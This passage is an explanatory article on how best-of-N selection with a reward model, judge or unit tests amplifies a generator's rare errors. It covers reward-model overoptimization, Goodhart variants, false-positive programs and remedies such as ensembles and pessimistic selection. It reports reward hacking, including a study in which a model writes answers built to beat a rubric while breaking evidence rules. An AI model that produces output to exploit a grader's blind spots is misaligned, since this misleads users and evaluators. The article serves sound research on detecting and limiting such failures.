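# How a learned selector's optimization pressure concentrates on a candidate generator's blind spots

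## Generators, selectors and what selection does to rare errors

Many AI systems produce an output in two stages. A generator proposes several candidates, then a selector scores each candidate and picks one. The generator may be a language model that writes answers, a policy that suggests movements for a robot, or a retriever that pulls documents from an index. The selector may be called a reward model, verifier, judge, reranker or scorer. The set of candidates is called the pool, and N is its size.

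Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. A language model writes 16 draft answers, a scoring model scores each one, and the user sees the draft with the highest score. This procedure is called best-of-N, here with N = 16. Suppose also that one draft in a hundred cites a nonexistent study with a precise figure in hours, and that the scoring model scores drafts with such figures highest. Without the scoring model, one user in a hundred would read about the invented study. With it, about one in seven would.

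Engineers build systems this way because generating another draft takes only a little computing time, while a person choosing the best draft has to read them all. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can often tell which of two answers is better when they would struggle to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a selector to predict them, so that it can replace the human judges on every later question. The selector assigns each candidate a number, called the proxy score. A candidate's true value is how well it meets the developers' actual objective.

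Best-of-N often works without changing the generator. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports a significant gain in human preference with only four candidates. The intuition, set out in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. Coverage is the probability that at least one candidate in the pool is good.

### Blind spots in the two stages

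A missing candidate is a good option that the generator never or almost never proposes. If none of its drafts gives the right storage time for rice, for example, no selector can choose that answer. The invented study is instead an unflagged error, which is a bad option that the generator proposes as readily as a good one because its training did not teach it the difference.

Unflagged errors arise easily because the generator and selector often serve different goals. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a made-up citation can be plausible text. The scoring model learns which answers people prefer. When developers train or tune the generator and selector for different goals, this is called objective mismatch. It is not a fault in itself, since developers may add a selector to supply a goal that the generator lacks.

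The selector also has blind spots, which are kinds of candidate whose true value it misjudges. Selection makes an error more common only if the generator proposes the error and the selector scores it too high. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes this condition as whether a method can "produce and favor" the behaviour. A scoring model that overrates invented studies does no damage if the language model never invents any. If the scoring model reliably marks invented studies down, users see fewer of them with selection than without.

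There is reason to think such an overlap is more common than chance alone would make it, because developers usually test a selector on ordinary output from the generator, where a rare error hardly shows. An error that occurs in one draft out of 200 will turn up about five times among 1,000 test answers, and a selector that misjudges all five loses half a percentage point of accuracy. Wahi likewise argues that a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect a calibration figure and still dominate the output after selection. On the training side, Yu and colleagues describe how best-of-N picks more atypical answers as N grows. These answers lie outside the reward model's training data, so their high scores can rest on spurious correlations.

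### How often a rare error wins

Let q be the probability that a single draw contains the error, and assume that draws are independent and that the selector always ranks the error first. The error then wins whenever it appears at all. One draw misses it with probability 1 − q, and N draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. Best-of-N therefore returns the error with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

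For q = 1% this gives 1% at N = 1, about 15% at N = 16 and about 63% at N = 100.

The result can never exceed Nq, the sum of N chances of size q, so selection amplifies an error at most N-fold. Amplification comes close to this ceiling when the pool is small and the error is rare (nearly 15-fold at N = 16), and falls further below it as the pool grows (63-fold at N = 100). The ceiling holds for any selector, however bad, because a candidate must be in the pool to win. For the same reason, an error with q = 0 stays at zero.

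A selector that always ranks the error first is the worst case. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the winner for any ranking without ties. A given output wins with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N, where F is the probability that a random draw scores no higher than that output and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. An error ranked first has F = 1 and F⁻ = 1 − q, so it wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is the formula above.

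Now suppose an error, again with q = 1%, outscores 90% of the drafts but loses to the best 9%. Its share of the selected answers rises from 1% to about 4% at N = 10, then falls to 3.6% at N = 16 and to about 0.005% at N = 100. So a moderately overrated error can become more common among answers selected from small pools and nearly disappear from those selected from large ones. At large N, the selected answers come almost entirely from the very top of the selector's ranking.

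Selection can also surface excellent answers. If a good answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw and the selector ranks it first whenever it appears, selecting from 100 draws returns it 63% of the time. This is the coverage formula, and the same arithmetic makes the invented study more common among selected answers.

### How far best-of-N moves from the generator

Selection pressure is how strongly selection shifts outputs away from what the generator would produce alone. It rises with N and with the sharpness of the choice. Researchers usually measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each output has a log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of its probability with selection divided by its probability without selection. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over the outputs that selection returns. It is measured in nats and equals zero when selection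 leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

For best-of-N the divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is about 1.8 nats at N = 16 and 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. Much of the earlier literature treated this expression as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, and showed with a two-outcome example how loose it can be. If a generator produces two outputs equally often and the selector prefers one of them, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the expression grows without limit. The bound is nearly exact when every single output is so improbable that the pool is unlikely to contain it twice, which is the usual situation with long texts.

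A rare error can become much more common with only a small KL divergence. A selector that only raised the invented study from 1% to 15% of answers would account for just 0.27 of the 1.8 nats. Wahi derives a limit on how much selection can increase the average overrating. If the selector's error, defined as the proxy score minus the true value, always lies within an interval of width M, the increase is at most M times the square root of half the KL divergence. If the proxy score and true value both run from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2. At N = 16 the limit is then 1.9, which guarantees almost nothing because the largest conceivable increase is 2. A tighter version needs a known ceiling on the selector's error at each distance from the generator, and that ceiling has to be estimated for the selector in use.

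A greater distance does not always mean more danger, either. Wahi's counterexample has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a selector that wrongly gives full marks to one of them. Cutting that output's probability from a third to 15% moves the system 0.280 nats from its starting point and reduces the average overrating, while raising it to 40% moves the system only 0.013 nats and increases the overrating. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) likewise advises against using KL to compare different methods of optimization, because a very small but targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

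Wahi proves that if one method can reach everything another can, its worst case is at least as bad. A system that may use any pool size up to 100 therefore has a worst case at least as bad as that of a system limited to 16, though it may never perform that badly.

### Overrated winners

Selection inflates the winner's score even when the selector has no systematic bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose 16 drafts are equally good and the selector scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean zero and standard deviation one. The draft with the highest error wins, and its score is too high by about 1.77 on average, a figure given by Hu and Tang (2026) in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

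The inflation grows slowly with the size of the pool. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's values of 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten, and gives a short proof that the average inflation is never negative. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best option. On average, the best option's score equals its true value, and the winner's true value cannot be higher than the best option's.

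The user loses nothing in this example because all 16 drafts were equally good, but anyone who believes the inflated number is misled. The inflation shrinks when the options truly differ in quality. In Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaces faulty simulation results in the original paper, three options spaced one standard deviation of noise apart yield an inflation of 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

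Hu and Tang give a general formula for candidates whose true values vary at random. The share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real equals the variance of true value divided by the variance of the scores. If true value varies as much as the noise does, the best of 16 candidates appears to be 2.5 units above average but is really 1.25 units above. Half the apparent advantage is noise, but the user is still better off with selection than without it.

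Errors are often biased. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes in a discussion of auctions that when biases differ between candidates, the winner is also selected on its bias. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates the two situations. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In its regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy selects partly for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest recruits will tend to be less exceptional in ability than in height.

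The extremal form is worse. Here selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The selector may have learned a simplification that was adequate for ordinary candidates, or the relation itself may change at some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model will go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. (Manheim and Garrabrant's causal and adversarial forms need somebody to intervene in the system or to work against it. Choosing from a fixed pool is enough for the regressional and extremal ones.)

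Of the two forms, only the extremal one readily explains a decline in true value. Gao and colleagues show that when true value is normally distributed and the noise is independent of it and either normal or very small, true value keeps rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. In their reward-model experiments, true value rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization, which they attribute mostly to the extremal form. Independent noise can also cause harm, however. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Depending on the tail, pushing the measure further can be merely useless or actively harmful. A candidate that appears once in 200 draws with a wildly inflated score is the kind of discrepancy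 that lengthens the tail.

Large errors can also be harmless. If the selector overrates every candidate by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and best-of-N returns the same winner. Liu and colleagues explain that human comparisons could not reveal such a constant, since they carry information only about differences between scores. The harm depends on how much the error varies within the pool. According to *CriticJEPA* (2026), a study of robot planning with a learned predictive model, the loss from a wrong choice from a fixed pool is no greater than the range of the prediction errors across that pool. If the selector overrates every candidate by 2 to 3 points, the user loses at most one point. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) similarly traces the start of exploitation to how the scorer orders the planner's top plans, regardless of how well it fits the training labels.

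### Three questions for any two-stage system

When a system with a selector returns bad outputs, the fault may lie in the candidate pool, the scoring, or the combination of the two. Three questions help to tell these apart.

1. Does the error make up a larger share of the selected outputs than of the proposals, and does that share grow with the pool?
2. Would a perfect selector, one that picks by true value from the same pool, avoid the error?
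3. Does the failure change when developers change the generator and keep the selector fixed?

Wahi supplies a small numerical example on which all three have exact answers. A generator has five possible outputs:

| Output | Probability per draw | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

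The selector ranks a, b and c correctly and badly overrates the two rarest outputs. The formula for the winner's distribution gives the following averages, shown with those of a perfect selector on the same pools.

| N | Share of output e | Average proxy score | Average true value | True value, perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
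| 16 | 7.7% | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Selection at first more than doubles true value, and with eight candidates the learned selector is not far behind the perfect one. As the pool grows, the rare error becomes the usual output, and by 100 candidates the user would be slightly better off with a single random draw. A perfect selector avoids this failure at every pool size, so the cause is not a lack of good candidates. Changing the generator also prevents the failure. If the generator stops producing d and e and keeps the other three in the same proportions, the same flawed selector ranks everything in the pool correctly, and true value rises towards 0.90 as the pool grows.

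The answers to the second and third questions can both be yes, because the failure needs both stages and a repair to either one removes it. Developers can use the answers to see where a repair would work, which is more useful than knowing which stage was at fault. A no to the second question would point to a missing candidate, since even a perfect selector can only choose from the candidates it is given.

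The error does not have to be rare to do harm, either. Wahi also considers a selector that gives its top score to output a, which is worthless and already makes up half of all proposals. Selection can at most double that share, but true value falls from 0.31 to 0.18 even with a pool of two.

The answer to the third question is harder to predict in real systems, because a generator that is better by its own standard may suit the selector worse. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) found this in a vehicle planner. With the selector fixed, stronger training of the generator improved the best trajectory in the pool but could worsen the one the vehicle actually followed. The outcome can also improve even when the selector finds the best plan less often. In *CriticJEPA*, a fixed predictive model chose among eight plans at each of 300 points in a simulated maze. It found the best plan in 27% of cases when the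 plans came from retrieval and in 22% when they came from a learned, goal-directed generator, against 12.5% by chance. Yet the plans it chose from the learned generator ended closer to the goal, with an average error of 23.0 against 30.1, because that pool was better to begin with.

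## Language model answers chosen by a reward model

When the candidates are answers from a language model, the selector is often a reward model. Developers usually build one from a second language model, altered to output a single number instead of the next word. They train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. Usually, a one-point lead corresponds to a predicted chance of about 73% that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a three-point lead to about 95%. After training, the reward model scores each answer on its own.

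Yu and colleagues give an example of this going wrong on a school word problem. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's loads, which is 100 pounds. Out of 1,000 answers from a small language model, the reward model gave its top score to a long, neatly numbered solution that halved David's load instead of Sarah's and arrived at 50. The error was unflagged, and it fell in a selector blind spot because the reward model scored the otherwise fluent working around it.

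### The gold-standard experiment

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully what happens to answers like these as N grows. Human judgments at every pool size would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true value. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers from the generator, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. With these smaller models as selectors, they could measure both the proxy score and the true value for any N.

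Their best-of-N results fit a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the generator. The gain in true value is then

d(α − βd),

where α captures the early benefit of selection and β the later harm. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Because d is a square root, the KL divergence at which the whole gain has gone is four times the divergence at the peak. If the best pool had 16 answers, for example, the gain would disappear at around 4,200. Counted in drafts, the decline is slow.

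Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results from pools of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it still held. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models lost less to overoptimization. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The decline comes from the scoring, since a selector that used the gold score itself could never do worse with a larger pool. Gao and colleagues also compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters under the same reward model. The larger one started from a higher true value and gained less from selection. True value peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although the researchers had expected the larger generator to overoptimize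 faster. Generator size therefore made little difference to overoptimization, but this is weak evidence about generators in general, because the study tested only two sizes, and both generators came from the same model family and learned from the same human demonstrations. They may well have shared the same unflagged errors.

The experiment showed that overoptimization is regular enough to predict. It provides less evidence about rare errors, because it tracked average scores and did not classify the overrated answers. It also could not detect mistakes that the gold model shares with the people it replaced. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the result to apply to human judges.

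### A race between two top scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives a more detailed account for questions with right and wrong answers. It starts from the fact that best-of-N succeeds only if the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than the best-scoring wrong one. If each draw is correct with probability p, a large pool of N answers contains about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones.

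Two properties of the scores determine how accuracy changes with N. For small N, the trend depends on how ordinary answers score. Let a be the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. With two draws, selection matters only when one answer is correct and the other is wrong, so accuracy changes from p to p + p(1 − p)(2a − 1). It rises if a is above one half and falls if a is below. For very large N, the trend depends on the upper tails, meaning how often correct and wrong answers get extremely high scores. Accuracy can rise or fall in each range, which gives four patterns.

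| Which ordinary answers score higher? | Which group has the stronger upper tail? | Typical accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises throughout |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then recovers |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls throughout |

The third row is overoptimization. It arises easily if both groups have normally distributed scores, because the highest of m draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. This factor keeps growing with the pool, whereas the difference between the two means stays fixed. If wrong answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, their champion starts behind and climbs faster. Yano and colleagues estimate that it catches up at

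n* = exp[(gap between the means)² / (2 × (gap between the spreads)²)],

where spread means standard deviation. With a gap of 1 between the means and 0.4 between the spreads, n* is about 23. The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. If the gap between the means doubles, or the gap between the spreads halves, n* jumps to about 268,000.

Suppose that half of all answers are correct, that correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. These assumptions give the following exact probabilities.

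| N | Selected answer is correct | Pool contains a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 75% |
| 8 | 67% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 49% | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 37% | over 99.9% |

A perfect selector would achieve the accuracy in the right-hand column, so none of the later decline comes from a lack of correct answers. The table also shows that n* is a rough guide to the best pool size. Accuracy peaks at about 8 answers but is still about 65% at 23. Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which the two champions become equal, and in their own simulations it was close to the best pool size.

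A long upper tail of reward model scores does no harm if it belongs to the correct answers, but even then the failure rate falls slowly as the number of sampled answers, N, grows. A perfect selector's failure rate is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a sampled answer is correct, so it falls exponentially. With an imperfect reward model and normally distributed scores, the failure rate falls only at about the rate of a power of N.

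### Tests on real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on an existing collection of 10,000 answers per problem, covering 2,878 pairings of a generator with a mathematics or programming problem. Six reward models scored the answers. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71%, correct answers had the higher mean and wrong answers had the wider spread, which is the condition for a rise followed by a fall.

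Overall accuracy nevertheless kept rising. With one 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. For many problems, the turning point may lie beyond any pool size anyone would pay for. The assumption that scores are normally distributed is also rough. In a test on one generator's answers, a normal curve adequately fitted fewer than half of the score distributions for correct answers under four of the reward models. Skewed curves fitted better.

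Average accuracy over all problems improved as the pool grew, but selection did serious damage on some of them. On the problems where Yano and colleagues found overoptimization, accuracy with the same Skywork model fell from 15.7% at N = 32 to 4.9% at N = 8,192. This group includes only problems on which larger pools lowered accuracy, so the drop cannot show how common the failure is. It does show that the system can end up returning wrong answers to such problems 95% of the time.

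A developer could avoid some of this damage by stopping early, but nobody knows at the time which answers are correct. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses only the scores. After drawing at least 32 answers, a program fits two overlapping normal curves to their scores, treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers, and computes n*. It stops drawing if the curve with the lower mean is the wider one and the pool has already reached n*.

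The rule saved 32% of the computation at N = 8,192 with a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, and raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. On the damaged problems, it raised accuracy from 5.7% to 11.6%, still well below the 19.0% reached with 32 answers, so the rule often stops too late or not at all. It can also stop too soon when wrong answers have the higher mean but correct ones have the stronger tail, because accuracy would have recovered in a larger pool. Yano and colleagues found that combination in 1.4% of cases.

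### Which stage produces the spread

Wrong answers' scores could vary widely because the generator writes wrong answers of very uneven quality, or because the reward model scores similar wrong answers erratically. Yano and colleagues' figures allow a partial comparison of these two causes, because the same six reward models scored answers from two generators to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The table divides the variance of the wrong answers' scores by that of the correct answers' scores. When this ratio is above 1, the theory predicts that selection from very large pools favors wrong answers.

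| Reward model | Answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Answers from Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| RAMO | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Allen Institute | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 1.7B | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The ratio depends on both the reward model and the generator. Down the Llama column, the answers stay the same and the ratio runs from 0.6 to 2.2, so the reward model accounts for much of the variation. Across each row, the reward model stays the same, and the ratio is higher for Llama's answers in five rows out of six. A developer therefore cannot learn the spread from the reward model alone. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the newer of the two generators and was trained to follow instructions. Perhaps its correct answers resemble one another while its wrong ones range from nearly right to hopeless. However, these ratios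 describe a condition for failure, and a higher ratio need not mean a larger loss at any practical N.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports losses at a fixed N. The experiment combined four reward models with four generators and selected from 8,192 answers. The figures below give the change in accuracy after selection on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, as a percentage of each generator's starting accuracy.

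| Reward model | Phi-3-Small | Phi-3-Mini | Llama-3-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −3.1 | −5.6 | −4.4 | −12.1 |
| Gemma-RM | +1.2 | +4.1 | +11.5 | +22.5 |
| Llama-RM | +5.7 | +12.1 | +27.4 | +58.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +5.9 | +13.1 | +30.5 | +63.7 |

Here the reward model determined whether selection helped, and the generator determined by how much. Selection with OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, made every generator's results worse, while selection with any of the other three improved them. The generator mattered more on the harder MATH problems, where OASST reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy by 20% but left Phi-3-Mini's roughly unchanged. Changing the generator can therefore remove a loss caused by a fixed reward model, although changing the generator's size within one family did not do so for Gao and colleagues.

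### A null result with five candidates

Most of these pools are far larger than an ordinary product would use. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test with five candidates, in which selection caused no failures.

Their tasks press a model for a conclusion that the supplied evidence cannot support. In one, the model must give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, using documents that contain no prevention trials. To answer honestly, it has to explain that the documents don't support any such number. The selector was a rubric, or scoring guide, that one language model wrote and another applied. It differs from a reward model trained on human comparisons but does the same job. For the ivermectin task, one rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug had no effect.

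For each of 18 tasks, a language model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers, and the system picked the one with the highest score. In 5 tasks, none of the five answers was honest. In the other 13, the selected answer was always honest. Selection returned a dishonest answer in 28% of tasks, compared with 44% for a random pick from the same pools. A perfect selector would have failed on the same 5 tasks, and only changing the generator or enlarging the pool could have prevented those failures.

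The rubrics did have blind spots. A different model read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to beat it. In 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model had written the rubrics, this answer broke the evidence rules but scored at least as high as the honest one. The 18 tasks came from a harder subset, where attacks succeeded far more often. Even so, an ordinary generator writing five answers did not produce answers that exploited these blind spots.

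The sample is too small to show that this kind of selection is safe. Finding no failures in 13 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 20%, and nobody repeated the test with larger pools. The verdicts also depend on which model checks for dishonesty. In a separate test, Qin and colleagues ran three different checkers on the same set of attack answers and found success rates of 33%, 67% and 76%.

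### When selection is safe

The simplest safe case is when the reward model is perfectly accurate, so best-of-N always picks the best answer in the pool. A larger pool can then improve the result but never worsen it, because best-of-N never picks a worse answer over a better one.

For imperfect reward models, Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal policy. If values run from 0 to 1, the shortfall is, apart from constant factors, at most

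exp(−N/C) + √(N × ε²).

C is the largest factor by which the ideal policy raises the probability of any answer. If the ideal policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator does, C equals 1/p, which is 20 for a generator that is right 5% of the time. ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers.

The first term is the risk that the pool contains no good answer, and it shrinks quickly toward zero as N grows. The second is the risk that the winner is overrated, and it grows with N. It can become large even when the reward model looks accurate. An error that occurs once in 10,000 answers, and that the reward model overrates by a full point, adds only 0.0001 to ε². The second term is then 0.1 at N = 100, but it reaches 1 at N = 10,000, where the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N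 loses about as much as this term allows, so the large bound is not just a weakness of the proof.

The pool size that balances the two terms is roughly proportional to C, so a generator that is rarely right needs more candidates, and each extra candidate gives the reward model another chance to make a large mistake. With the right N, the shortfall is about √(C × ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues prove that no method with the same information can guarantee much better, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal for tasks with right and wrong answers.

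This no longer holds for tasks in which quality comes in many degrees. An ideal policy may then favor a few excellent answers that the generator almost never produces, which makes C enormous even if the policy raises most answers' probability only a little. The shortfall of best-of-N can then be on the order of ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of N, while a better method achieves a shortfall on the order of ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001.

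In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that true value changes direction at most once as selection pressure rises, which would make the right N easier to find. True value can then follow any of the four patterns above: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, or immediate decline.

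The theorem as stated covers any bounded true value, which is too broad. Suppose that answers between the top 10% and the top 1% of the reward model's ranking are correct, that those above them are wrong except for the top 0.01%, and that everything below the top 10% is wrong. Best-of-N is then right 9% of the time at N = 1, 71% at N = 25, 10% at N = 1,000 and almost always at N = 100,000, so accuracy rises, falls and rises again. Best-of-N does have a single turning point if true value changes direction at most once along the reward model's ranking. That is plausible for a reward model that is sound on ordinary answers and fails at the top. But a developer cannot be certain that accuracy will never recover after falling from a peak, or that a steady rise will continue.

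### Remedies

One early remedy was to train several reward models and combine their scores, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles help against overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one reward model to the next, and taking the lowest score protects against an answer that only some of them overrate. But neither method helps with an answer that all of them overrate, and reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some mistakes.

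Another approach is to favor high scores less strongly. In soft best-of-N, the system picks at random from the pool, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. A single setting adjusts the method from a uniform choice to ordinary best-of-N. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best setting or the best N. It needs examples with known true values, so it suits a developer who can check a sample of answers and expects later questions to resemble those in the sample.

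Huang and colleagues go further and separate the strength of selection from the size of the pool. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, computes a threshold from the scores in the pool, then accepts answers at random with a probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the threshold. This limits how much more common any answer can become than it was among the proposals. In ordinary best-of-N the limit is a factor of N, but here it depends on a caution setting, β. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8 and no answer can become more than ten times as common. An error that makes up 0.5% of proposals could then reach at most 5% of outputs, regardless of the pool's size.

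On GSM8K, this turned OASST's 12% loss with Mistral-7B into a 4% gain. The same ceiling also holds back good answers. With the much better ARMO-RM, Mistral-7B gained 53% under the pessimistic method and 64% under plain best-of-N. Even this comparison favored the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but left best-of-N at 8,192 answers without looking for its best pool size. Yu and colleagues argue that such methods are too conservative because they restrain all unusual answers alike. They also mention a variant that measures distance between answers by their content, but the computation it requires grows with the square of N.

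Caution, a remedy proposed by Yu and colleagues, targets atypical candidates most directly. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using only the generator's typical answers, so its predictions are poor for unfamiliar ones. The system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result. With this change, the laundry answer that had ranked first out of 1,000 fell to 996th.

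Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the only generator and OASST as the reward model. They trained the small network on GSM8K alone. The table shows accuracy at N = 512 and the best accuracy that the reward model reached at any N.

| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With caution, N = 512 | Familiarity alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
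| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution outperformed plain best-of-N even at the best pool size for best-of-N. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model did so badly in large pools that ignoring its score and picking the most familiar answer worked best. This means the generator's typical answers were much better than the ones the reward model chose, so almost all of the damage came from selection.

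Part of the gain may have little to do with reasoning. The prompt asked for the final number in a fixed format, and the laundry answer got both the format and the sum wrong. Yu and colleagues think the format was probably what made the answer look unfamiliar. A penalty that mainly enforces a format would help less on tasks without one. The most elaborate versions of the small network reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they had become good at predicting unusual answers too.

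Caution depends on the generator's errors being rare, because it penalizes unfamiliar answers. If a language model makes the same mistake in a third of its answers, that mistake is familiar and isn't penalized. An excellent answer that the model produces once in 1,000 attempts is as unfamiliar as a bizarre error, so the penalty lowers the ranking of both.

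## Programs chosen by tests and judges

Programs can be run, so a set of tests can select among them instead of a learned score. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. In the simplest arrangement, which researchers call resampling, a language model writes one program at a time until one passes the tests or the model has made N attempts. The user gets the first program that passes.

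Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. One task in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, is to return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that picked out the positive numbers but cut off their decimals. The original tests used only whole numbers, so the program passed. Such a program is a false positive, a wrong candidate that the selector accepts.

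Researchers can run the same tests on every generator's programs, so their experiments provide direct evidence of whether a failure changes when the generator changes and the selector stays fixed.

### A ceiling for weak generators

HumanEval has an average of 9.6 tests per task. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which raises the average to 764. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan selected programs with the original tests and measured their true value with the extended ones. They did the same with MBPP, another collection of simple exercises, and its extension MBPP+. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+.

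They used these programs to estimate how accurate each model would be with unlimited attempts. Weaker models had lower estimates, and many would be less accurate even with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was with one. This pattern held across several model families and came mostly from tasks with poor tests. It was stronger on the 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks where fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

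The ceilings are estimates because some weak models never produced a passing program for some tasks. One model made 1,000 attempts per task and still produced no passing program for many of them. If the extended tests also miss some bugs, the true ceilings are even lower.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the individual figures are out of date, but wrong programs still pass newer tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 examples from LiveCodeBench, a collection of more recent programming problems. It also checked 216 bug fixes that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and 4 were wrong. Bug fixes may be easier to test because the program is nearly right to begin with.

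### Why more attempts stop helping

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of success on a single task. It needs three probabilities:

- p, the probability that the generator writes a correct program in one attempt
- t, the probability that the tests accept a correct program
- f, the probability that the tests accept a wrong program

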